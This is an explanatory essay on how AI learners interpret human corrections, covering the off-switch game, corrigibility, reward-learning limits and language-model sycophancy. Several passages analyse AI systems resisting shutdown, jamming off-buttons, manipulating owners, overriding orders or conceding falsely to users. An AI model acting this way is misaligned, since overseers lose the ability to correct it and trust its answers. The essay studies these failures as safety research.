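The damage is greater if she reads some kinds of request more than others. If she checks short changes to the code but approves long ones without reading them, most of the faults she misses will be in long changes. An agent that learns from approvals will then treat long changes as its safest work, and training may push it to make more of them. Some users also let the agent act without asking, and then the only feedback is an interruption. An interruption is evidence that the user was watching at that moment, but the lack of one is as ambiguous as the robot owner's silence about the crumbs.

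### Asking, checking and keeping records

The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask a question such as "Are the crumbs by the toaster all right?" The owner then has to look, and her answer separates approval from the other four possibilities. In *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), programs that could ask questions did better in tests with paid online workers than programs that could only answer them. But each question takes some of her attention, and a robot that asks about every worktop will soon get careless answers. It should save its questions for cases where a wrong guess would matter and her silence is hard to interpret.

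*Spot checks* measure how far a learner can trust silence in general. The teacher carefully reviews a few uncorrected actions, chosen at random because teachers already look hardest where they expect trouble. A few checks can reveal a high error rate, but confirming a very low one takes many more. If 26% of the uncorrected actions are wrong, ten checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, ten checks will usually find none, and it takes about 300 checks without an error to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. Spot checks estimate the share of uncorrected actions that are wrong, but a feedback model needs the share of errors that the teacher misses. To estimate that, the learner divides the number of errors she probably missed by the total number of errors, including those she corrected.

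A learner can also keep a separate record of the actions that nobody looked at. A household robot may be able to detect whether its owner was in the room, and a coding agent may be able to detect whether the user opened the file before approving the change. If the owner was out for 70 of 100 uncorrected wipes, the robot should learn from the other 30 and treat the 70 as missing data. If she later complains about crumbs, the record would also show which of the robot's habits she never had the chance to judge.

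A teacher may be in the room without watching, or open a file without reading it, so the record needs at least three entries: "fine" when she says so, "seen without comment" when she probably looked, and "not looked at". Only "fine" is approval. The learner can weight "seen without comment" based on its spot checks and should give "not looked at" no weight.

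## Telling a bad teacher from an unfamiliar goal

A teacher's verdict may make no sense to a learner even when she has clearly looked at what it did. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and that cannot tell the two kinds apart. Its supervisor always correctly lets it open push doors by itself and refuses the others, but the robot sees her approve one door and refuse another that looks the same. If half the doors are push doors, her decisions look as random to the robot as coin tosses.

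A supervisor who tossed a coin would leave a similar record. The robot should stop listening to her, but it should keep listening to the competent supervisor and look for what distinguishes the doors. Repeating questions helps to tell the two supervisors apart. If the robot asks about ten doors twice, the competent supervisor repeats all ten answers, while a coin-tosser does so about once in 1,000 tries. But a supervisor who refuses every pull door because she wrongly believes they all lead to the cellar would also pass this test.

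Basich and colleagues' robot predicts how often its supervisor will approve each action, without needing to choose an explanation for her answers. It then picks one of four levels of autonomy: leave the job to a person, ask permission, act while someone watches, or act alone. If her answers look random, it may choose a low level. That is safe, but she has to keep helping with doors for as long as the robot lacks the concept that explains her answers. In a simulated campus, the robot could see each door's colour but had to learn what the colours meant in each building. It needed about 275 responses to find the best level almost everywhere on a fixed delivery route, and about 375 when it delivered all over the campus.

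### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

A learner that tries to find the right explanation faces a problem of principle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation shows what a person wants unless the learner already assumes something about how she pursues it. Their argument runs as follows:

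1. A person's behaviour results from a goal and a way of acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the way of acting her *planner*, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour.
2. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects them. One that produces this behaviour whatever the goal will do.
3. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already grants the learner perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation.
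4. Preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) doesn't help either, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones add almost nothing to that.
5. An explanation that people would find sensible is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.
6. The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

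The table applies this to the supervisor. Each row predicts every one of her answers.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| the robot to open only doors it can manage | she judges well |
| the robot to get stuck | she always does the opposite of what would help her |
| nothing | she gives these answers whatever she wants |
| to give exactly these answers | she does what she wants |

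Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove step 4 for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only argue for step 5. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible explanation would have to record such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases.

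These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. If people do pursue goals in biased ways, their goals and biases might be the shortest description of what they do. The same arguments would count against physics, where "everything that happens, happens" plus a full list of events is an absurd explanation that fits all the data.

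The second row of the table is harder to dismiss because it reverses both the goal and the planner from the first row. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either row. The same symmetry prevents a learner from telling three honest experts and one liar from three liars and one honest expert.

The same behavior can also fit opposite goals without any sabotage. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has a stronger one. She would be acting rationally in either case. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which goal she has, but only because we already assume a lot about how people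 behave.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This alone is not enough, because a person who always sabotages her own goals also plans consistently. To help rule out sabotage, they also assume either that she comes close to getting what she wants or that the learner knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

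The researchers simulated people who moved around a grid towards good squares and away from bad ones, each with a bias. Some saw only nearby rewards, some underestimated the risk of slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. A neural network learned how each person turned goals into routes, and the researchers then ran it in reverse to infer goals from new routes.

Learning a person's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped, even when the learner knew some of the goals. Assuming a slightly wrong model of people and planning exactly therefore worked better. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers should combine known human biases with learning from data. A more accurate network might change the comparison, so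 it remains open whether modest assumptions are enough in principle.

Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work, as people often do. A learner that instead assumes she overvalues short-term pleasures may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

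### Noticing that no known goal explains a push

A learner can also check whether any of the goals it knows explains the teacher's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by estimating the reliability parameter b together with the goal. The estimate of b is high if the teacher's actions look efficient for some known goal. Otherwise it is low for every goal, and the learner's beliefs hardly change.

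In one example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model includes three possible concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. The robot infers the right goal and a high b from a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, and the same goal with a lower b from a real person's clumsier one. When a perfect demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, which is not one of the three concerns, the robot spreads probability over all the goals and infers its lowest values of b.

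Demonstrations leave time for this calculation, but the robot has to respond to a push at once. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

b = k / (2λ(E − E_min))

E is the squared strength of the actual push, and E_min is that of the smallest one. k is the number of independent ways in which she can push, and λ sets how much she minds the effort. Suppose E is 25. If she pushes the arm almost straight down towards the table, E_min might be 24, so the difference between E and E_min is 1. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops a little as a result, E_min might be 1, so the difference is 24 and b is 24 times lower.

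The robot turns b into a probability that a known goal explains the push. To do this, it uses earlier pushes from people who had been told what to correct. It then changes its estimate of the goal by

step size × that probability × the change the push made in the known features

The robot learns as usual if the probability is 1 and learns nothing if it is 0. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person kept pushing a robot to make it hold a mug upright, but the robot represented only distance from the table. When b was fixed, the robot learned a false preference about the table, and its path wobbled. When b was estimated from each push, its path stayed smooth and it learned much less that was false, but it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

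A robot can't tell from a low b whether the teacher is careless or has a goal the robot doesn't know. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite confusion, in which a known goal explains an unfamiliar one fairly well and the remaining mismatch looks like slight error. This will happen more often the more goals a robot knows. Each push may fit some known goal, and the robot may need many pushes to find that no single goal fits them all.

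### What more evidence buys

More pushes can also help the robot tell carelessness from an unfamiliar goal. Suppose the robot records 100 measurements that don't appear in any of its goals, such as the tilt of the mug and the height of its own elbow. After eight pushes that it couldn't explain, it finds that every one made the mug more upright. If the pushes were careless, each measurement would be as likely to rise as to fall on each push, and a given one would move the same way all eight times with a probability of 2/256. Among 100 unrelated measurements, an average of 0.8 would do this by chance, so the pattern is weak evidence of an unfamiliar goal. After 16 pushes the average would be 0.003, and if all 16 had made the mug more upright, the robot should ask the owner about it.

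*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) goes further by having the robot choose its own questions. It deals with a teacher who shares the robot's concepts but cannot attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The robot uses the variation in the demonstrations to estimate which features the teacher taught well and which she neglected, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and ignores the irrelevant ones. It then asks the teacher to compare movements that differ mainly in the neglected features.

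In simulation, this raised the quality of the robot's movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method for choosing questions. The researchers also tried telling the teacher which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the method and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. But the robots in that study already had correct information about which features the teaching had neglected, so it didn't test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

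In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because her answers focused on that feature and no longer showed how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise it. The method also assumes that every feature that matters is already on the robot's list. It could help a robot that has "push or pull" on its list but was never taught about it, but not the robot in the door example, which cannot perceive the difference.

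### What agreement between raters shows

A learner with several teachers can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any right answers. Suppose three raters answer the same yes/no questions. Anna and Beth agree 74% of the time, Anna and Cora 66%, and Beth and Cora 62%. Assume that their errors are independent, that each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right, and that all three do better than chance. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a rater's *edge* is twice her accuracy minus 1, then for any two raters

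2 × agreement − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

The products of the teachers' edges are 0.48 for Anna and Beth, 0.32 for Anna and Cora, and 0.24 for Beth and Cora. Multiplying the two that include Anna and dividing by the third gives the square of her edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Beth's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, or 80% accuracy, and Cora's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, or 70%. If we didn't assume that the teachers beat chance, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well.

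This takes a lot of data. With 100 shared questions, the estimate for Anna would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 by about 2.5. An error that raters share does more harm, because more data doesn't correct it. The table shows each rater's true accuracy and the accuracy that the method infers.

| | Anna | Beth | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, inferred 90% | 80%, inferred 80% | 70%, inferred 70% |
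| All three share a misconception about a tenth of the questions | 81%, inferred 90% | 72%, inferred 83% | 63%, inferred 74% |
| Beth and Cora pick the longer answer on a quarter of the questions, and it is right half the time | 90%, inferred 72% | 72.5%, inferred 90% | 65%, inferred 77% |

In the last row, the method ranks Anna, the best rater, last because it treats Beth and Cora's shared habit as skill. If the learner weights the three raters by their inferred accuracy, Beth's vote outweighs the other two combined. The learner will then always follow Beth and be right 72.5% of the time, instead of the 90% it would get by following Anna.

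Three raters give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the learner can't detect the problem from the rates. A fourth rater, Dora, gives six rates for four unknowns. If errors are independent, multiplying the product for Anna and Beth by the one for Cora and Dora gives the same result as pairing the four in either of the other two ways. If Dora is independent and 80% accurate, the shared habit makes one of these results 0.21 and the other two 0.065. The learner can then tell that either Beth and Cora or Anna and Dora share an error, and a fifth independent rater would settle which. But agreement is little help when all the raters share a habit. If all four share the misconception in the second row, the results are 0.168, 0.165 and 0.168, which would be almost impossible to tell from independent errors.

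### Checks that do not depend on other raters

Some learners can check a teacher against the results of their own actions. The door robot finds out whether a door opens by trying it. If it tries 50 doors and its supervisor's verdict matches the result on 45, it can estimate that she is right about 90% of the time. It might then trust her about doors it hasn't tried.

However, the check can mislead if the robot's measure of success is incomplete. Suppose the teacher rejects a door that turns out to open easily. The robot counts this as a mistake, but she may have rejected it because a baby was asleep behind it. The disagreement could therefore still come from either a bad teacher or an unfamiliar goal. Apparent mistakes scattered over many doors suggest carelessness, while repeated rejections of the same door suggest a reason the robot doesn't know.

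*Questions with known answers* are another check. A developer mixes them in with the real questions and counts how many each rater gets right. This applies Shah and colleagues' assumption that some goals are known, and Ghosal and colleagues estimated b in a similar way. It needs less data than comparing raters. With 100 questions, the estimate for a 90% accurate rater is typically off by 3 points instead of 8, and it doesn't matter whether raters share mistakes. But raters who recognise the test questions may take more care over them. The questions also cover only what the developer already understands, so a developer who doesn't know that push doors matter won't write a question about them.

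### Choosing whom to ask

A teacher's reliability often depends on the topic, which some researchers call the *expertise problem*. Suppose a household robot looks after an elderly man and learns from his nurse and his daughter. The nurse is right 95% of the time about his medicines and 70% of the time about his meals, and the daughter's percentages are the reverse. If they disagree about a medicine, a robot with one trust value per person treats their answers as equally likely to be right. A robot with a separate trust value for each person on each topic gives the nurse an 89% chance of being right.

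The robot can also use these values to decide whom to ask. The information formula in the section on insincere teachers gives 0.71 bits for the nurse's answer about a medicine and 0.12 for the daughter's, so one question to the nurse provides about as much information as six to the daughter. But this approach requires the robot to estimate many more numbers. If it spreads 100 test questions over ten topics, its estimate of a 90% accurate teacher's accuracy is typically off by 9 or 10 percentage points on each topic.

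A teacher who sometimes errs can be more useful than one who never does. A teacher who never errs picks the better option whether it is slightly better or much better, so the robot can learn only the order of the options from her comparisons. A noisily rational teacher errs more often when the gap is small, so if the robot knows her b and can ask about many similar cases, it can work out the size of the gap from her error rate. This matters when the robot has to weigh one concern against another, such as a slightly colder meal against a medicine given an hour late.

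### What a wrong estimate costs

Any of these methods can misjudge a teacher, and the consequences depend on whether it overestimates or underestimates the teacher's reliability. Suppose a learner collects labels on an action until it is at least 99% sure whether the action is right. The table shows how often the learner reaches the wrong conclusion and how many labels it needs on average.

| Teacher's real accuracy | Learner assumes 95% | Learner assumes 80% | Learner assumes 60% |
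|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% wrong, 2 labels | almost never wrong, 4 labels | almost never wrong, 13 labels |
| 80% | 6% wrong, 3 labels | 0.4% wrong, 7 labels | almost never wrong, 20 labels |
| 60% | 31% wrong, 4 labels | 16% wrong, 13 labels | 0.8% wrong, 59 labels |

A learner that overestimates its teacher's reliability draws false conclusions, while one that underestimates it wastes her time. This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that assuming too much reliability usually does more harm than assuming too little. The pattern holds only when the teacher's errors are random, because a lower estimate merely delays the effect of systematic errors.

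Underestimating a teacher's reliability can be worse when the learner gets only one warning. Suppose a kitchen robot is 80% sure that it may carry a knife past the cat, and its owner, who is right 95% of the time, says "no". If the robot knows how reliable she is, its confidence falls to 17% and it stops. If it thinks she is right 60% of the time, its confidence falls only to 73%, and it carries the knife past the cat.

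## Whether to follow a correction that seems wrong

A robot may have good reason to follow a correction that it thinks is probably wrong. When the kitchen robot's owner said "no", the robot had to judge what this showed about carrying knives past the cat, and then decide whether to stop. The robot that thought its owner was right 60% of the time was still 73% sure that it could go ahead. Suppose that, compared with stopping, carrying on gains 1 point if the robot is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. Carrying on is then worth 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 3 = −0.08 points on average, so the robot should stop.

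A learner can also comply without knowing the reason. If the owner says "not there" as the robot sets down a vase, she may be worried about the edge of the shelf or about the sunlight, and putting the vase on a shaded table deals with both. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every action that suits the teacher's real goal would also suit another goal, the learner can remain uncertain of the real goal even if the teacher never errs.

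### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot whose goal is to help a person has a reason to let her switch it off. The robot can take an action at once without asking her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a pile of old papers. This is worth +10 if they are rubbish, which the robot thinks 60% likely, and −10 if its owner needs them. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and its owner judges rightly with probability q, she lets it throw out rubbish with probability q and papers she needs with probability 1 − q. Deferring to her is therefore worth

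0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

| How often the owner judges rightly | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

Deferring to the teacher is better only if her chance of being right, q, exceeds the robot's own, 0.6. The same threshold applies after she says "stop". If she is right exactly 60% of the time, her "stop" lowers the robot's confidence from 60% to 50%. If she is any less reliable, its confidence stays above 50%, so carrying on is still the better choice.

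When a mistake does more harm than a success does good, the robot should be willing to defer to less reliable people. For example, a robot might be 95% sure that a woman's papers are rubbish. If throwing out rubbish is worth 10 and throwing out papers she needs is worth −100, acting alone has an expected value of 4.5. Deferring to her has an expected value of 14.5q − 5, where q is the probability that she is right, so deferring is better if she is right more than about 66% of the time.

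Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the teacher never errs, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the teacher might decide wrongly. The case for deferring therefore depends on the learner being unsure what the teacher wants and on the teacher being good at choosing what she wants.

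For teachers who sometimes err, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is then

σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

Here S is the average rate at which the teacher's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the button at random, S would be 0 and the robot could only do worse by waiting for her decision. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

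Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

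### Obeying or inferring

A learner might do better to work out what an unreliable teacher wants than to follow her instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two robots whose owner gives an order at every step. One always obeys. The other estimates what she cares about from all her orders so far, then does whatever suits that best, even if she has ordered something else.

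An obedient robot can never do better than its owner's decisions. If an owner tells her car which road to take home and picks the quicker one nine evenings out of ten, a car that infers what she wants takes the quicker road on the tenth evening too, against her instruction. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers its owner's wishes, if it has a correct model of her and makes the best use of it, does at least as well on average as an obedient one at every step. They also prove that it always obeys only if she never errs. In the long run, it gains more over an obedient robot when its owner is less reliable, though it takes longer to learn what she wants.

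The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. Misjudging the reliability parameter b does no harm if the robot picks the preferences that best explain its owner's orders, because a wrong b only rescales its estimates, as in RLHF. But leaving out something the owner cares about is damaging. For example, suppose a robot makes weak, medium or strong coffee and assumes that its owner's enjoyment steadily rises or steadily falls with strength. Medium is never the single best choice under that assumption, so the robot has no reason to make it, however often she orders it.

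In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. A robot with a good model would have followed nearly all of them. If the robot would have rejected more than a few, it probably has the wrong model and should keep obeying. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

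### When the learner cannot see its own mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a fault in a learner may stop it from recognising a correction it needs. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person whose goal only she knows.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences its owner has. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it calculates 2 or 54 for the risky action. The faulty robot can learn from its owner's orders which preference she has, but it takes the risky action either way because both numbers are greater than 1. It is uncertain about her goal, as the off-switch game requires, but the values it considers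 do not include the true −50.

The owner then loses 50 in 5% of cases. Even with the best possible orders, she can expect only 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so she would be better off without the robot. An off button that the robot may ignore does not help. If the robot always shuts down when she tells it to, regardless of its own calculations, she can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which gives her an average result of 0.9.

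A human can stop a faulty robot with a shutdown button only while she can reach the button. If the robot finds a route on which she cannot press it, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expected to get by continuing, the robot will still avoid the button whenever doing so earns it even slightly more.

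Carey also shows how Milli and colleagues' trial period can fail. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its owner always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then does the bad one every time. Carey chose the numbers and faults to make a point, so these examples do not show how common such failures would be. But a shutdown button exists for the cases in which other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on them. Carey recommends a separate shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify and that a learner has no reason to remove.

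A learner can also influence the human judgement it defers to. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* criticises CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) for assuming that people know their own values and pursue them rationally, or with a specific kind of random error. If a machine can change what its owner wants, for example by tricking or drugging her, it may do so because her new wishes are easier to satisfy.

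### The case for always accepting correction

These learners all fail because they accept a correction only when their own calculations favour doing so, and those calculations may be what needs correcting. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The definition does not require the creators to be right. A corrigible system lets them change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety devices or at least reports them, and builds only subsystems that they can also correct.

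Soares and colleagues argue that programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly on the first attempt, and that a machine with the wrong goals has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. Uncertainty is not enough to prevent this. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing displeasure. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn, but it will still resist being switched off when it starts drugging people.

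The argument works with a much less reliable teacher than the off-switch game requires. Suppose a teacher stops a robot 100 times when the robot is confident that it is right. In 95 cases the robot is right, and it loses 1 point by stopping. In the other five it has a fault it cannot detect, and it would lose 100 points by carrying on. It loses 95 points in total if it always stops and 500 if it always follows its own judgement. The robot should therefore stop every time, even though the teacher is wrong in 95% of cases. A robot that knew these figures would choose to stop without a rule, but a faulty robot doesn't know them, so it needs a rule.

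Such a rule is hard to write into a machine's goals. Suppose completing a task scores 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the off button. If shutting down scores 0, the machine's expected score is 5, so it would give up 1 point to jam the button and score 9. If shutting down scores 20, the machine does best by making the programmers press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

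Soares and colleagues examine a fix called *utility indifference*, which adjusts the score for shutting down so that it always equals what the machine would have expected if it had not been shut down. The machine then has no reason to jam the off button, but it also has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. It also plans as if the button will never be pressed, which can lead to strange choices. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It expects 5 from watching the toss but 10 from building an arm that presses the button on tails, because heads is then the only outcome in which the button isn't pressed. The researchers found no solution that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

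### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's language models should behave and is used in training them, puts not undermining appropriate human oversight before acting ethically when the two conflict. Anthropic's reason, which resembles Soares and colleagues', is that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. Anthropic therefore wants the model not to undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop, even if it is confident in its own reasoning.

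Anthropic says accepting oversight does not mean blind obedience, to users or to the company itself. A model may raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline a task. Anthropic also accepts that this could lead to bad outcomes in extreme cases, since the model should not undermine appropriate oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous attack with biological weapons. The company warns that its models may not always behave as the document intends.

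OpenAI puts more weight on following instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) asks models to follow a defined chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this means following the specification itself and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue it on their own initiative. It says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

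In an online discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer. They argue that a model with its own long-term goals might conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good, while a model that only follows current instructions would have no reason to. But a model without its own goals also has less reason to refuse a harmful instruction.

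### When the teacher is wrong or malicious

A learner that accepts every correction also accepts its teacher's mistakes. If the owner wrongly thinks the robot is giving her father the wrong medicine and tells it to stop, he misses a dose. If a burglar tells it to stop calling the police, it obeys. In the calculation with 100 stops, compliance was better because each needless stop counted as a loss of only 1. If each counted as a loss of 10, always stopping would lead to a total loss of 950, and the robot would do better to follow its own judgement.

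Restricting who can give binding corrections is one way to limit the damage. Anthropic's rule covers corrections from appropriately authorised people and does not require the model to do whatever a user says. A household robot would need to check that the person correcting it is its owner. This check does not help if the owner is malicious or someone has stolen her password.

The learner can also *comply but object*. The robot puts down the medicine and says that the label matches the prescription. The owner keeps control and gets the information she needs to reverse her decision. Like questions, objections work only if they are rare.

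If there is time, the learner can ask first. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that an action is right, and its owner, who is right 80% of the time, says "stop". The robot's confidence falls to 27%. If it asks her to look again and she repeats her answer, its confidence falls to 9%, provided that her second look is independent of the first. But if her first answer came from a mistaken belief, she would give the same answer again. A question that gives her new information, such as "did you see that the label matches?", is therefore more useful than "are you sure?" Anthropic advises raising concerns before a task begins, because leaving a job half-finished can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting.

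The most important distinction is between an order to stop and an order to act. An order to stop usually leads to inaction, which the owner can reverse later, while an order to act can lead to almost anything. A robot could therefore accept "stop" from its owner without argument but refuse "pour the bleach into the soup". This policy would deny a malicious teacher most of what she might want. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for robots that have to make such choices. In one scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and cite a safety concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety and trust.

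Stopping is not always safe. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine told to stop partway through constructing a building should let go of its heavy equipment at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has built. A car that obeys "stop" by halting on a motorway could also endanger people. Designers have to decide in advance what a safe stop is for each task, because a learner that is free to interpret "stop" for itself could interpret it in a way that lets it carry on.

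### Language models that give way to false corrections

If a user tells a chatbot that its correct answer is wrong, it may apologise and agree with her. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a term that also covers flattery and other ways of telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of human preferences, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

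Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to concede even when the user is wrong. Suppose users object to 100 of a chatbot's answers and are right about 70 of them. Each user believes the objection, so each prefers a reply that concedes over one that defends the original answer. The preferred reply therefore concedes in all 100 cases but is correct in only 70. A reward model fitted to these choices will favour conceding over being correct, and a chatbot trained to score well on it learns to concede whether or not the user is right. Real raters are less uniform, but Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers for a reward model sometimes sacrificed truthfulness to sycophancy. They conclude that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

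Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, through versions trained on example answers and on preferences, to the released products. They measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a user's claim shifted that answer. They also varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was said to be and how strongly the person stated it.

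Every version with further training dropped answers because a user objected, while base models seldom did. This fits the explanation based on approval, but further training also includes imitating example answers, so the comparison does not show that approval alone is responsible. Yao and colleagues found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A learner that weighed the evidence would give up firmly held answers less often. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time about yes/no questions. If the model is 60% sure of its answer, her objection should lower its confidence to 27%, and it should switch. If it is 99% sure, her objection should lower its confidence only to 96%, and it should keep its answer.

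A model is sometimes right to give way. A model that never changes its mind would pass any test made up only of false objections, so tests need valid corrections too, as the table shows. In this example, a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. It is 99% accurate on half of them and 61% accurate on the other half, and it can distinguish the two halves. The user objects whenever she disagrees, and her mistakes are independent of the model's. The table gives the number of right answers after her objections.

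| User's accuracy | Model never gives way | Model always gives way | Model gives way only where the user is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 90 | about 95 |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The user who is right 90% of the time objects to 18 wrong answers and 8 right ones. The obliging model accepts the 8 false corrections, but it still ends up with more right answers than the stubborn model, which rejects all 18 valid ones. It does so even though it would fail every test with a false objection. With the less accurate user, the obliging model is the worst of the three. A model that always accepts its user's corrections is exactly as accurate as that user, just as the robot that always obeys can never outperform its owner.

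The share of answers that a model abandons is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless researchers also report how often the objections were right and how sure the model was. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods and identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They object that researchers do not test how people perceive the answers, although flattery depends on the person being flattered. They also argue that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour.

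A language model can also follow an instruction without accepting the claim behind it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to change the date of the Treaty of Versailles in her report from 1919 to 1920. The chatbot can make the change, since it is her report, and tell her that the treaty was signed in 1919. If it instead apologises for getting the date wrong, it gives her no warning that her date is incorrect.
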